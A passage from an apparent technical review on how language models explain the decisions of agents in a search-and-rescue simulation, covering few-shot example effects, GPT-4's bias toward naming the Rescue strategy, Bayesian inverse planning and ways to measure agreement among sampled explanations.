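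The uncorrected answer is Rescue. But the record has doubled the probability of Search and lowered that of Rescue, so the corrected answer is Search. The correction assumes that all three behaviours are equally common. If most of the agents at the site follow Rescue, part of the bias towards Rescue is justified.

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) studies what happens when a prompt's examples contain explanations as well as answers. In the simplest task, a model reads a few invented facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and must work out who hangs out with a student. The explanation consists of the two facts that support the answer.

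The example explanations taught two OpenAI models what an explanation should look like much better than they taught them to stick to the text. The older model, InstructGPT, always copied the form of the examples. When it answered first and then explained, 95.2% of its explanations fitted the answer, but only 51.6% consisted of facts that were in the text. With the newer model, text-davinci-002, the share consisting of facts in the text rose to 83.2%.

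The invented facts were useful because they usually accompanied wrong answers. When Ye and Durrett had a program reject answers whose explanations were not in the text and take the model's next choice, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. Invented facts are not useful in this way when a model explains an agent's action, because the model doesn't choose the action. A false statement about rubble shows that the explanation is faulty, but it isn't evidence that the agent did something else.

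A wrong example doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers. Ye and Durrett cite 2022 research by Min and colleagues suggesting that models may not use the labels in their examples as people expect. Reading the mismatched Search example therefore doesn't show how much harm it did.

Recent models still depend on the examples in their prompts, and three may be too few. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to find passages in news articles that exploit readers' cognitive biases. They tested each model with no examples, with three and with ten. Three examples significantly improved only two models at recognising which biases an article exploited, and none at marking the passages. Ten examples significantly improved four models at the first task and five at the second. Even with ten, each model did worse on between 4 and 13 of the 50 articles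 than it had with no examples.

The errors suggest that the models learned surface cues. For example, one of the biases is using an expert's authority in place of evidence, and the models marked many passages that merely cited an expert. For the three biases with the most obvious cues, only 9.2% of the marked passages matched those that human annotators chose, even with ten examples in the prompt. An explainer of an agent's decisions could make the same kind of error by treating rubble as a sign of Rescue whenever it appears in the record.

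Examples can also strengthen a preference the model already has. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could tell "sensing" learners from "intuitive" ones. This is closer to the explainer's task, since the models had to infer a hidden trait from what a person did. Both models favoured "sensing" without examples, and favoured it more strongly with them. With examples, GPT-4o recognised 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones, slightly worse than if it had answered "sensing" every time. On another trait, the examples reversed GPT-4o's preference.

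Adding examples to a prompt can make a model's accuracy depend more on their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put the same examples into five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation was low on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks, where the examples contained worked solutions, it grew as the number of examples increased. The experiments used two open models with 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Explaining an agent's decision requires reasoning from a record to a motive, so order may well affect it as it does the reasoning tasks, but this is untested.

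A small set of examples also can't show every kind of answer. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) points out that with six possible labels, three examples leave half without a demonstration. The search-and-rescue prompt has the same problem, because two agents with three behaviours each make six combinations of agent and behaviour. The study compared prompts with three and six examples, but its sample was too small to show whether the missing demonstrations affected accuracy.

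Some older evidence suggests that coverage helps. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, compared randomly chosen examples with sets that contained at least one example of every label. Across three sizes of the open model Llama 2 and five datasets, full coverage gave higher accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. It would be easy to give an explainer an example for each behaviour, but the coverage would be only nominal unless the explanations also matched the behaviours.

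### Hedging that comes from the examples

Examples can also influence how confident an explanation sounds. In the path version of the Search example, the expert wrote that "it appears" the engineer is looking for rubble and that it "may be" moving towards a certain room. The version with the whole state contains "likely". The Pacman and BabyAI examples have no hedging words. In them, Pacman goes south "because there is food in that direction and no ghost", and the BabyAI agent moves forward to reach the red ball.

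The expert had good reason to be cautious, because the path fits more than one target. But an explainer that copies the style will write "may be" about every engineer and never about Pacman, regardless of how clear each decision is. A reader will probably take "may be" as a warning that the particular decision is uncertain.

A hedge is informative only if it is more common in wrong explanations than in right ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are right, and that the explainer hedges in 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 72 of the 90 hedged explanations (80%) are right, and so are 8 of the 10 unhedged ones (80%), so the hedge doesn't help the reader judge whether an explanation is right.

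Better examples might help the explainer learn when to be cautious. They could include a firm explanation where the record makes the motive clear and a cautious one where it doesn't. One can test for copied hedging by explaining the same decisions twice, once with firm examples and once with hedged ones. If the explanations hedge only when the examples do, the hedges reveal little about the decisions. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

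### Measuring doubt by changing the examples

The influence of examples can be used to measure doubt about an explanation. If an explainer names Search with one reasonable set of examples and Rescue with another, the record is not enough to tell which is correct. Ling and colleagues give a way to calculate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the choice of examples.

Let Y be the behaviour that an explanation names and D the set of examples in the prompt. The entropy H(Y) measures how spread out the answers are:

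H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

It is 0 if every explanation names the same behaviour. For two behaviours, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, when each comes up half the time. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The total splits into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; D) + E[H(Y | D)]

The last term is the average entropy of the answers when the example set is fixed, so it reflects variation within each set. The rest of the total entropy is I(Y; D), the mutual information between answer and example set, which measures how much the answers depend on which set is in the prompt.

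Suppose someone samples ten explanations of the engineer's ambiguous step east with each of two example sets. The counts are invented:

| Example set | Names Rescue | Names Search | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.325 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.500 |
| Both together | 11 | 9 | 0.688 |

The average entropy within the sets is (0.325 + 0.500) / 2, or 0.413 nats. The total entropy is 0.688 nats, so the choice of examples accounts for the other 0.275 nats, or 40% of the variation. Someone who used only set A would find Rescue named in nine out of ten explanations and might think the matter was clear.

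The total would also be 0.688 if each set had produced 11 mentions of Rescue in 20 samples, but none of it would come from the examples. Rewriting the examples would then be unlikely to help, and it would make more sense to look for what is missing from the record.

With so few samples, a small value for I(Y; D) can be due to chance. Even if the sets had no effect, the estimate from twenty explanations would average about 0.025 nats, because two groups of ten rarely match exactly. The example's value of 0.275 nats is well above that.

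Papers differ in what they mean by "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Ling and colleagues call the part that comes from the examples "aleatoric" and the rest "epistemic". Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) roughly reverse the two terms in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) use "epistemic" only for uncertainty that comes from having too few examples in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. The terms "variation between example sets" and "variation within example sets" are easier to use.

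Variation between sets has a mixed record at catching wrong answers. Ling and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% would be chance. In 30 tests with Llama 2, variation between sets scored from 51% to 82%, and variation within sets did better in 26 of them. When the researchers took the examples from an unrelated task, variation between sets dropped to about 50%. Variation between sets is therefore more useful for finding out whether a prompt is fragile than for deciding whether a particular explanation is wrong.

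Chung and colleagues tested Ling and colleagues' measure on multiple-choice questions, making the examples more ambiguous by increasing the share that had two correct answers. A good measure should rise with that share, but on Llama 2 this one fell slightly, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.38. The measure did better when they put wrong labels into the examples. On multiple-choice questions, its correlation with the share of wrong labels was 0.73 for the largest Llama 2 model but only 0.17 for the smallest.

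Ling and colleagues applied the method to tasks in which the answer is a single label, and they warn that it may be of limited use for longer text, because it is hard to tell which words carry the meaning. To use it on explanations of agents, someone would first have to sort each explanation by the behaviour it names. The result would measure doubt about the strategy, but not about the specific room the engineer is heading for, unless they also sorted the explanations by room.

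The example sets also need to differ in ways that could change the explanation. If one expert wrote all of them and explained Search by referring to rubble each time, the explainer might name Rescue whichever set it was given. I(Y; D) would then be close to zero even though every explanation of a Search engineer would be wrong.

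## What the explainer gets right and what it assumes

An explainer that cites rubble for every Search agent could do so with any set of examples. The error shows only when someone compares the explanations with the agents' real goals. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-4 in 2023 and published the same scores again in 2025. They compared prompts that included a decision path, prompts that included state-action samples, and prompts that gave the whole current state and the action but no record of the agent's other behaviour. A human expert marked whether each explanation gave the right strategy, category and goal.

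### Scores for intent

Zhang and colleagues scored ambiguous, long-term and short-term states separately. In long-term states, the agent is heading for a room, rubble or a victim but won't reach it in the next time step, while in short-term states it will get there in that step. Each percentage below comes from 20 decisions, ten by the medic and ten by the engineer, so one decision is worth five percentage points.

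| Behaviour and prompt | Long-term strategy | Long-term category | Long-term goal | Short-term strategy | Short-term category | Short-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, decision path | 70% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescue, samples | 75% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rescue, no record | 25% | 25% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Search, decision path | 90% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
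| Search, samples | 40% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Search, no record | 20% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 90% | 90% |

Decision paths worked best for identifying the strategy in almost every condition. Zhang and colleagues name long-term Rescue as the only exception, where samples led by one decision on strategy and one on category. But their table shows a larger exception for short-term Search decisions, where GPT-4 named the right goal 70% of the time with paths, 95% with samples and 90% with no record.

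This is probably because a path can leave out information that points to the agent's goal. When a Search agent is about to enter an unexplored room, that room is usually its goal. The whole state shows that the room is unexplored, but the path shows this only if the tree tested it.

The path prompt also did badly at identifying the goal in long-term Search states. GPT-4 recognised the strategy in 18 of 20 cases but named the right room in only five. The other prompts did even worse. An exploring agent often has several unexplored rooms left, and its path may not show which one it will visit next. Someone who read these explanations would usually learn that the engineer was exploring, but would often expect it to go to the wrong room.

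For short-term Search decisions with no record, GPT-4 nearly always noticed that the agent was going to an unexplored room, but in more than half the cases it did not conclude that exploration was the agent's priority.

### Hallucinations

Explanations based on paths contained far fewer hallucinations:

| Decisions | Decision path | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 12% | 38% |
| Rescue, short-term | 0% | 12% |
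| Rescue, ambiguous | 5% | 32% |
| Search, long-term | 15% | 60% |
| Search, short-term | 8% | 32% |
| Search, ambiguous | 15% | 22% |
| Fixed | 5% | 30% |

(A rate of 12% is impossible with 20 cases, so these figures probably rest on more judgments than the accuracy scores.)

GPT-4's explanations were sometimes more likely to contain a hallucination when it had more information. For Fixed agents, 57% of the explanations based on state-action samples contained one, nearly twice the rate with no record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had no record, so it made fewer claims that could be wrong.

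With no record, every explanation of an ambiguous Search state gave the wrong strategy, but only 22% contained a hallucination. Most had their facts right, so checking each statement against the state would not have exposed the mistake.

### The default to Rescue

The gap between the prompts was widest in ambiguous states and for Fixed agents. These are the scores for strategy:

| Decisions | Decision path | Samples | No record |
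|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without a path, GPT-4 did not recognise the Search strategy in any of 40 attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it assumes Rescue when a move fits more than one behaviour, and that only the path overrides this assumption. They draw the same conclusion for Fixed agents, to which GPT-4 attributed an interest in rubble and victims that the agents did not have. (Many of the human participants expected Rescue too.)

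Zhang and colleagues describe the path as enforcing a strong enough "prior over agent behavior". Its effect is easier to see in the earlier example, in which the engineer steps east from (1, 0). The whole state includes rubble in (2, 1), close to the engineer, whose job is to clear it. A path made up mainly of tests for exploration may not mention that rubble, so GPT-4 has less opportunity to infer the wrong motive.

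GPT-4 doesn't seem to default to Rescue every time it lacks a record. Doing so would have produced a high score on long-term Rescue states, but GPT-4 identified the strategy in only five of 20. It also identified Search in eight of 20 short-term cases with no record, when the agent was about to enter an unexplored room. When a move could serve either strategy, GPT-4 seems to explain the move by rubble and victims rather than exploration.

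Always answering "Rescue" would be right in 20 of the 40 ambiguous cases. Despite its preference for Rescue, GPT-4 was right in 14 with no record and in 12 with samples, so it also gave wrong or incomplete accounts of agents that were following Rescue.

### How firm the result is

Twenty cases leave a lot of room for chance. The intervals below are the usual exact 95% intervals for a proportion:

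| Decisions and prompt | Correct strategy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous, decision path | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| Search, ambiguous, samples or no record | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Fixed, decision path | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| Fixed, samples | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |

The advantage of paths in these cases is much too large to be chance, although the true accuracy could be well below 90%. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, on the goal in short-term Search states, paths scored 14 of 20 and samples scored 19. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time.

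The intervals also assume independent cases, which is doubtful for paths because all of an agent's paths come from the same tree.

Accuracy was scored by hand only for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 and two open models, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the three explanations of each decision with a correct one and rank them. Path-based explanations usually ranked first, but in Pacman, GPT-4's explanations written with no record ranked first for correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those written with paths. These rankings don't show whether the other models share the preference for Rescue.

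It is also hard to tell which feature of the path made the difference, because the prompts differed in several ways.

**Format.** GPT-4 received paths as sentences but whole states as rows of ones and zeros. An explored room containing rubble appears as [1, 0, 1, 0, 0], and GPT-4 had to remember what each position means. This could explain many of the hallucinations. It explains the zero for Search less well, because GPT-4 read the same kind of array when it recognised Rescue in 60% to 70% of ambiguous cases. If it had only misread digits, it should have made mistakes in both directions. But a model that can't find the pattern in the digits may fall back on what it expects, so the format could have strengthened the default.

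The path prompts include a warning that the agent may not act optimally, but the search-and-rescue prompts that Zhang and colleagues print for the other two conditions do not. The difference matters most for Fixed agents, because an explainer without the warning has little reason to consider that an agent might walk past a victim without any purpose.

The slant towards rubble in the printed Search example may have contributed to the default, but it can't explain the difference between the prompts, because every prompt had the same slant.

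Writing the whole state in sentences and adding the warning would separate these influences from the effect of the path. Such a long prompt was a problem for the models of 2023 but is not one now.

### Why behaviour does not settle intent

A better format would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the same behaviour can have different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this goes. They split an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner takes the reward function and outputs a policy:

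π = p(R)

An observer who knows an agent's policy π perfectly can predict every action, but can't work out the agent's reward function R from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, because for every R there is a planner that produces π. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π.

Their other examples are just as simple. Applied to an engineer who always walks to the nearest rubble and clears it, they would look like this:

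| What the engineer wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To clear rubble | It picks the best action for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows fixed instructions that produce these actions |
| To leave rubble where it is | It always picks the worst action for its goal |

All three engineers do the same thing in every state, so no amount of watching would tell them apart.

Choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the account in which the agent wants to clear rubble and the one in which it wants to leave it are about equally simple. To choose between them, the observer needs an assumption about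 what the agent is likely to want or how sensibly it acts, and can't get that assumption from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people often agree about each other's motives because they share such assumptions.

Their argument is about human preferences, and some of these accounts seem too contrived to matter in practice, but one describes a real agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The Fixed agent has no goal and follows set instructions. GPT-4 wrongly assumed that the agent's moves served a purpose.

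Choosing between Search and Rescue is much easier because there are only two possible behaviours, and the next move distinguishes them. More observation resolves this kind of uncertainty, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour generally requires strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments can identify a goal in principle: the observer sees everything, the agent pursues its goal optimally and carries it over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design environments to test the agent. A medic's human partner who asks a question in the middle of a rescue can't run such tests.

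The explainer therefore has to assume something about the agent, and Rescue is a reasonable first guess at a disaster site. The guess becomes a problem when the explainer presents it as a finding or ignores evidence against it.

### What a calibrated explainer would say

Bayes' rule shows how to combine an assumption with evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use it to model how people infer goals:

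P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The term before it is the likelihood, which measures how well the goal predicts the actions. The posterior is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

Baker and colleagues get the likelihood by assuming that agents usually take efficient routes but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher if reaching the goal after that action takes less effort. The agent almost always takes the best action when β is large, but often wanders when β is small.

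In a test of the model, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. While the dot was on the shortest route to both A and B, people rated these goals about equally likely. Once it passed a wall and stepped towards one of them, their uncertainty disappeared. In another version, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B was less likely, because they reasoned that it would have used the gap if B had been its goal.

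The engineer's step east from (1, 0) is like the early part of the dot's route. Search and Rescue both predict the step equally well, so the posterior is the same as the prior, and the step provides no evidence about which one the engineer is following. A good explanation would be that the engineer is going either to explore (3, 0) or to clear the rubble in (2, 1), and that its next move will show which.

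Like the unused gap, other facts could change how likely Rescue is. If the engineer had already been in (2, 1) and left the rubble there, Rescue would be much less likely. The state doesn't show whether this happened, because it lists which rooms the agents have explored but not which agent explored each one.

An explainer is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Of all the motives to which it assigns 80%, about 80% should be correct. Calibration does not require an explainer to begin without expectations, but strong evidence has to be able to overcome them. Suppose it starts with a 95% prior on Rescue and 5% on Search. It then receives a path full of exploration tests, a record with a likelihood of 0.9 under Search and 0.01 under Rescue. These numbers are invented:

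| | Search | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of the record | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0450 | 0.0095 |
| Posterior | 83% | 17% |

The prior favours Rescue by 19 to 1, but the record favours Search by 90 to 1, so Search is more probable. The explanation should name Search and acknowledge that Rescue is still possible. If the record had been only ten times as likely under Search as under Rescue, the posterior for Search would have been 34%, and Rescue would still have been more probable.

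The calculation also suggests caution in interpreting the score of zero in ambiguous Search states. Suppose an explainer names only the more probable behaviour. If the evidence is neutral, it will name Rescue every time, whether its prior for Rescue is 51% or 99%. The score therefore shows that GPT-4's preference for Rescue decided the answer, but that preference may have been slight.

The hard part in practice is estimating how probable the record would be under each behaviour. Two recent systems do part of this work outside a single free-form answer. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model lists possible preferences and estimates, in a separate call for each, how likely the agent's action would be under that preference. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the posterior. The study compares this method with a version in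 which the language model works out the posterior itself, and with an ideal Bayesian observer.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a similar division of labour to teach robots from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, writes possible intents as short programs. A planner scores how rational the demonstration would be under each program, and the model uses the scores to improve the programs. The robot then carries out the best program in a new scene, which also tests whether the inferred intent was right. The method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than that of systems without this planning-based inference.

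Both methods need a good set of candidate motives. The robot system also assumes that the demonstrator is roughly rational, so an agent like Fixed could mislead it.

There is a way to express doubt without trusting the model's own probabilities. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, used it for a vision-language model that chooses which of several possible robot actions fits a user's instruction. Such models are often overconfident when the instruction is ambiguous. The researchers corrected for this with conformal prediction:

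1. They collected cases with known correct answers and noted the probability that the model gave to each correct answer.
2. They set a cut-off low enough for the correct answers to pass it in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.
3. In new cases, the system kept every option above the cut-off.

The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks the user what they meant if several do. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over systems without calibration. An explainer could use the same procedure to return "Search or Rescue" for the step east. An explainer that usually gave the correct motive a low probability would have a low cut-off and list more motives. But the procedure would require a collection of decisions with known motives, and the new decisions would have to resemble them.

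### Disguised environments and newer models

GPT-4 is an old model, and later research has examined whether newer ones also rely on expectations from training. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 to explain why trained agents had failed. One of the environments was Lunar Lander, a well-known test game in which a spacecraft must land upright in a marked area. A language model's training data may describe how such landings usually go wrong, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model used the record.

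The researchers disguised the game to separate what the models remembered about it from what they inferred from the evidence. They removed its name from the prompt and reversed the eight-number representation of the state. The models explained 44 failed landings with and without the disguise, and GPT-5 graded their explanations against ones written by people.

With the disguise, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, but those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 had relied more on the record. All three models also followed the instructions better and wrote more concisely.

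The evidence for this is fairly weak. The differences were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their disguise may not have hidden the game completely. The disguise may also have made the record harder to read, which could lower correctness even in a model that used no memory. GPT-5 graded its own explanations along with the others. One researcher reviewed all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable, but there was no second human rater.

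Prior knowledge of what agents usually do helps as long as the agent behaves typically, and it had opposite effects in the two studies. In Lunar Lander, the name of the game seems to have helped two of the models, probably because the agents were trying to do what the game normally requires. In search and rescue, GPT-4's expectations were right for Rescue agents but wrong for the other two behaviours.

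Neither study repeated the ambiguous cases with neutral names for the medic, victims and rubble. This test would also help to find the source of the Rescue default, because if GPT-4 stopped favouring Rescue, the original words would be responsible.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether evidence changes a model's answer. They gave models a planning problem, a list of possible goals and part of an agent's action sequence, with no worked examples, and asked for the probability of each goal. An answer counted as correct if the real goal had the highest probability, alone or tied. The problems came from four domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, and had about 14 possible goals on average.

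| Share of actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |

The landmark method doesn't use a language model. For each goal, it lists actions that any plan for that goal must include and counts how many the agent has already taken.

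GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it stays anchored to its prior knowledge of the domains, which resembles what Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-4. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, because GPT-4o made some use of the evidence, though not much. As it saw more actions, it ranked fewer goals first or joint first, and the average proportion of those goals that were correct rose from 16% to 32%.

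GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, used it far better. The high scores at 10% are partly due to ties. GPT-5.4 tied an average of 4.6 goals for first place at that stage and only 1.3 after seeing every action, so it improved more than the table suggests. GPT-5.4 still had trouble with long plans. In the domain with the longest plans, where robots move containers at a dock, it found the right goal in only 54% of cases after seeing every action, compared with 93% for GPT-OSS-20B.

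Newer models can thus change their answer about an agent's goal when they see more of its behaviour, though some do so much better than others. The task was easier than Zhang and colleagues' in two ways. The models chose from a list that always contained the right answer, whereas GPT-4 had to come up with exploration as a motive itself. Every agent in the benchmark was also pursuing one of the listed goals, so the models never had to recognise an agent with no goal, such as the Fixed agents.

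## How agreement among sampled explanations is measured

The accuracy scores for GPT-4 come from one explanation of each decision, so they don't show whether it would have given the same account if asked again. Checking this is easy, and unlike an accuracy score, it doesn't require anyone to know the agent's real goal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what to vary between attempts.
2. Draw N explanations of the same decision.
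3. Decide which of them say the same thing.
4. Turn the result into a score.

The third step alone can make the same samples look consistent or inconsistent. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. The models explained their answers and listed the factors behind them.

| What the study compared | Lowest and highest model average |
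|---|---|
| Answers (share of runs that agreed) | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| Explanations (embedding similarity, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs) | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| Lists of factors (overlap, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs) | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The models were quite consistent by the first measure, but by the last they hardly ever gave the same reasons twice. Different wording may explain some of the gap, if "fever" and "raised temperature" counted as different factors.

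### What to vary

The simplest method is to send the same prompt N times and let random sampling produce the differences. Each request should start a new conversation, because an explainer that can read its earlier answers may repeat them.

The temperature affects the score. In the earlier example of a choice between "unexplored" (0.6) and "rubble" (0.4), two samples contain the same word 52% of the time at temperature 1, 57% at temperature 0.5 and always at temperature 0. A report of high agreement therefore means little unless it states the temperature.

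Resampling leaves the record, the examples and the model as they were, and a fault in any of them can affect all N explanations. To expose such a fault, one has to vary the part that contains it:

| What varies | What disagreement can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | A motive that the explainer picked by chance | Faults in the record or prompt, and a strong default in the model |
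| Wording of the prompt | Dependence on phrasing or format | Faults in the record, and a slant in the examples |
| Example set | A motive copied from particular examples | A slant that all the sets share |
| Surrogate tree | Tests that are on the path by chance | Missing features, and facts that always occur together |
| Language model | One model's default | A default that the models share |

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, used the first two methods on maths and common-sense questions. They sampled five explanations at temperature 1, and separately had a model rewrite each question in ten ways. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares explanations of the same prediction under different prompts, in a task where a model decides whether two database entries describe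 the same thing. Some of the explanations often disagreed.

Rewording must not change the content. If someone rewrote "room (2, 1) doesn't contain rubble" as "room (2, 1) is clear", the explainer might infer that the engineer had already cleared it, and any change in the explanation would then be due to the altered meaning.

Changing the example set works in the same way, and the entropy calculation described earlier separates its effect from that of random sampling.

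One could train several surrogate trees on different samples of the agent's behaviour, run the same state through each, and have the explainer work from each path. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) tests a similar idea on classifiers that make equivalent predictions but can rely on different features. It scores how well four models' explanations of a case agree, then compares them with a fifth model's. When the score was above 0.7, the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5.

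For an agent, this might show that some trees test for rubble where others test for unexplored rooms. But when two tests fit the data equally well, a training program may always choose the one that comes first in its list of features. All the trees would then agree because of the order of the list, so it's worth shuffling the features too.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the three most important features that different models cite for the same decisions. Average overlap between models was 0.676 in one task and 0.729 in the other. Overlap was higher within a model family, at 0.827 for different settings of GPT-5.4 in the first task and 0.81 to 0.85 for pairs of Claude models in the second. Agreement among three models from one company is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than agreement among three from different companies, although even unrelated models may have learned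 the same expectations from similar text.

Varying everything at once gives the widest test but doesn't show what caused a disagreement. If ten explanations come from ten different trees and ten different wordings, a split between Search and Rescue could be due to the trees or the wordings. The results are easier to interpret if only one part varies at a time, with a batch of plain resamples for comparison.

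### Deciding which explanations say the same thing

Consider three explanations of the engineer's ambiguous step east:

- **A:** "The engineer moves east to room (2, 0) because it prioritizes exploring rooms over removing rubble."
- **B:** "The engineer moves east to room (2, 0) because it prioritizes removing rubble over exploring rooms."
- **C:** "The agent wants to see the whole site before it starts clearing debris."

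A and C both describe Search, while B describes Rescue. A good comparison method should therefore group A with C and keep B apart.

**Word overlap** does the opposite. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. A and B contain the same 15 words, so they score 1. A and C share only "the", "to" and "it" out of 24 different words, so they score 0.125. Measures that also compare runs of words, such as BLEU, would give A and B less than a perfect score, but still a much higher one than A and C. Zhang and colleagues decided against scoring their explanations with BLEU because it works well only on large collections of text.

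**Embeddings** handle synonyms better. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

This should bring C closer to A, because "debris" and "rubble" have similar meanings. It may not separate A from B much, because both describe the same agent, rooms and tasks. All explanations of one decision share a topic, so their embeddings can be similar even when the motives differ. A similarity cut-off for counting two explanations as the same therefore needs testing on pairs that people have already sorted.

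Two texts pass the test of **mutual entailment** if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true while the other is false. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) counts two answers as the same if they pass this test, and uses a language model to judge whether they do. A and B contradict each other, so they fail the test. A and C should pass if the judge has the context, since "the whole site" means the rooms and "debris" means the rubble.

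The test can be too strict about detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the method treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. It would also count "the engineer is going to clear rubble" and "the engineer is going to clear the rubble in (2, 1)" as different explanations.

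For some of their tests, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This creates a different problem, because the number of groups could depend on which explanation comes first. For example, "going to clear rubble" would match both "going to clear the rubble in (2, 1)" and "going to clear the rubble in (3, 4)", which do not match each other.

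Longer explanations can be compared step by step. For every step in one explanation, Tanneru and colleagues check whether any step in the other matches it, and then do the same in reverse:

agreement(a, b) = (steps of a with a match in b + steps of b with a match in a) / (Nₐ + N_b)

Here Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of steps in the two explanations. Suppose two explanations have three steps each. Both state that the engineer is in (1, 0) and that the move leads to (2, 0), but the third step names Search in one and Rescue in the other. Four of the six steps have a match, so the score is 0.67, even though the explanations disagree about the only thing the reader asked.

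**Extraction** avoids this by comparing only the strategy, category and goal given in each explanation. A person or a language model reads each explanation and enters these three items in a short form. Two explanations agree at a given level if their entries match. The strategy entry would be "Search" for A and C, and "Rescue" for B. Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy at the same three levels, but entries can agree here without being correct.

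Of the four methods, extraction suits agents best because the possible strategies and rooms are known in advance. The form needs an option for explanations that name two motives or none. Without it, whoever fills in the form has to guess, and a reader who expects Rescue could mark ten vague explanations as Rescue.

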